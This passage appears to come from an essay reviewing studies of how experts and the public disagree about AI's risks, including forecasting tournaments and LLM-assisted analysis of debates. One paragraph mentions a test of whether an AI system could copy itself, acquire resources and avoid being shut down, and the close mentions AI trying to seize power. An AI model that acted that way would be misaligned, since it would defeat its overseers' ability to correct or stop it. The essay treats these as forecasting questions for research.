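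Truong and colleagues conclude that Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what counts as evidence. That seems right, and it explains why they so rarely make progress. But the models described Yudkowsky's scenario as testable, which is generous. He sets out a definite sequence of events, but nobody could safely run it to the end, so Andreessen's complaint about testability still stands.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. They also disagree about whether good AI systems could stop bad ones and whether there would be a second chance after a failure. Across the podcast, Truong and colleagues found that people arguing about extinction mainly differ on whether designers can foresee what a complex system will do. People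 arguing about jobs mainly differ on whether earlier technologies are a guide to AI. The researchers found little disagreement about moral values in either debate.

Some disagreements are about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about what society owes people who lose from a change that benefits people on average. The totals may also undercount value judgements, because the labels are not quite consistent. When a model gave a disagreement an invalid label, Truong and colleagues sorted it by hand and counted disputes over what is good enough evidence as value judgements. But the models labelled a similar dispute, between Andreessen and Yudkowsky over testing, as factual.

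The method has improved since the paper first appeared in December 2025. Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. One or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments in November 2025 and 4 of 200 in June 2026. However, the students were judging finished extractions, and it is easier to approve an extraction than to produce the same one independently. The guests are also an unusual sample. About 88% are men, and academics and technology executives make up over 60% of those who discuss AI risk. A podcast with more union organisers or pastors as guests would probably have included more disagreement about values.

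A larger problem is that the models analysed what people said, which may not be why they hold their views. Kahan's theory predicts that someone defending their group will sincerely argue about facts, but someone who had simply read different books would do the same. Truong and colleagues make no claim about where the premises come from. They found that technology executives were somewhat less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions, which could reflect the executives' interests or their knowledge of the technology.

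In *VET*, Morris (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers the public a simpler tool for rating statements about AI on valence (how good or bad AI is), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it will improve and spread). "Hype" statements present AI as good, powerful and advancing quickly, and "Doom" statements differ only in presenting it as bad. "Denial" statements are hostile to AI and hold that it works poorly, while "Normalcy" covers more moderate positions.

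Separating effectiveness from trajectory is useful because a technology can work well and still spread slowly. Morris gives the example of driverless taxis, which have a better safety record than human drivers but reached the public much later than their makers predicted. But this is one scholar's classification, based on selected examples rather than a counted sample. Amodei appears under both Hype, for an optimistic essay, and Doom, for signing the 2023 statement on extinction, so the scheme would mislead anyone who used it to sort people rather than statements.

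Morris also takes a side while offering a tool for judging the sides. One charge against Doom narratives is that they lead people to overestimate "extremely low-probability events". The camps disagree about whether the probability is extremely low, and Geoffrey Hinton, whom Morris cites, has put it as high as 50%.

The Effective Altruism Forum analysis that sorted X accounts into five clusters is larger but rougher. Its X sample grew from about 50 hand-picked accounts and left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which removed many of the most influential people. The analysts also used a model to extract the main disagreements from a hand-picked set of essays. The disagreements were about the pace of progress, the main existential risk, economic effects, geopolitical strategy and how hard alignment is.

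To compare left and right, the analysts collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, Trump's social network. A model extracted some 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each site, then listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement on subjects discussed on both sites. These totals don't show that left and right agree half the time, because the analysts asked the model for both agreements and disagreements, and some points repeat others. The model also sometimes took sarcasm literally.

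The analysts wrote that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social. A reader replied that the analysts' chart seemed to show that 64% of Bluesky's claims were only somewhat negative, and that Truth Social had a larger share of very negative claims than Bluesky. One of the analysts called this a good point but stood by the more modest finding that Bluesky has hardly any praise for AI.

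### Whether opponents can change each other's minds

If the camps mostly disagree about facts and forecasts, long discussion should bring them closer. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 test of this by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction. The institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and debating each other's arguments.

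Eight weeks of serious discussion left the two groups very far apart. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved, though each group changed its own estimate by a fifth. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

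The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. They also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would bring the groups closer. The most useful was whether independent testers would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question was expected to close only a small part of the gap. The groups disagreed more about the distant future and about how much proof an alarming claim needs, as Andreessen and Yudkowsky do.

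This result fits Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's explanation fairly well, because the participants weren't defending a political party and had good reason to be accurate. But they could still have had other identities at stake, since a superforecaster may take pride in not falling for alarming stories, and someone who has given their career to AI safety would find it painful to conclude there was little danger.

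People who disagree about AI's future may still agree on what to do. *AI 2027* presents a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology. In November 2025 the two sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems and that governments should learn much more about what laboratories are doing. They also supported transparency and outside audits.

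The authors didn't record their forecasts before and after, so the essay can't show that anyone changed their views, and they still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world. They agreed partly by making some statements conditional. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that a far more capable system arriving soon would not be normal. A legislator could still use their list, because a law on audits doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive.

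Scoring forecasts makes mistakes harder to forget. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters scored 0.95 on that question and the specialists 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

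One question is weak evidence, but Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, found the same pattern when he scored 18 months of predictions. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

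These misses are somewhat correlated. If AI improves faster than expected for 18 months, everyone who expected slower progress will be wrong about mathematics, revenue and much else at once. A slowdown could make the same people's forecasts look accurate. Company leaders came closest, but they also had the most to gain from high forecasts, so their accuracy may partly come from a bias that happened to match what occurred.

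The forecasting record still weakens part of the sceptics' case. LeCun expects safety to improve along with capability, as it did with jet engines, but that is less reassuring if capability keeps arriving years before forecasters expect it. Someone who is wrong about how fast AI will improve could still be right that it won't try to seize power. Nobody has a scored record on that question, and a year without a catastrophe doesn't show that a forecaster who gave one a 20% chance was wrong.
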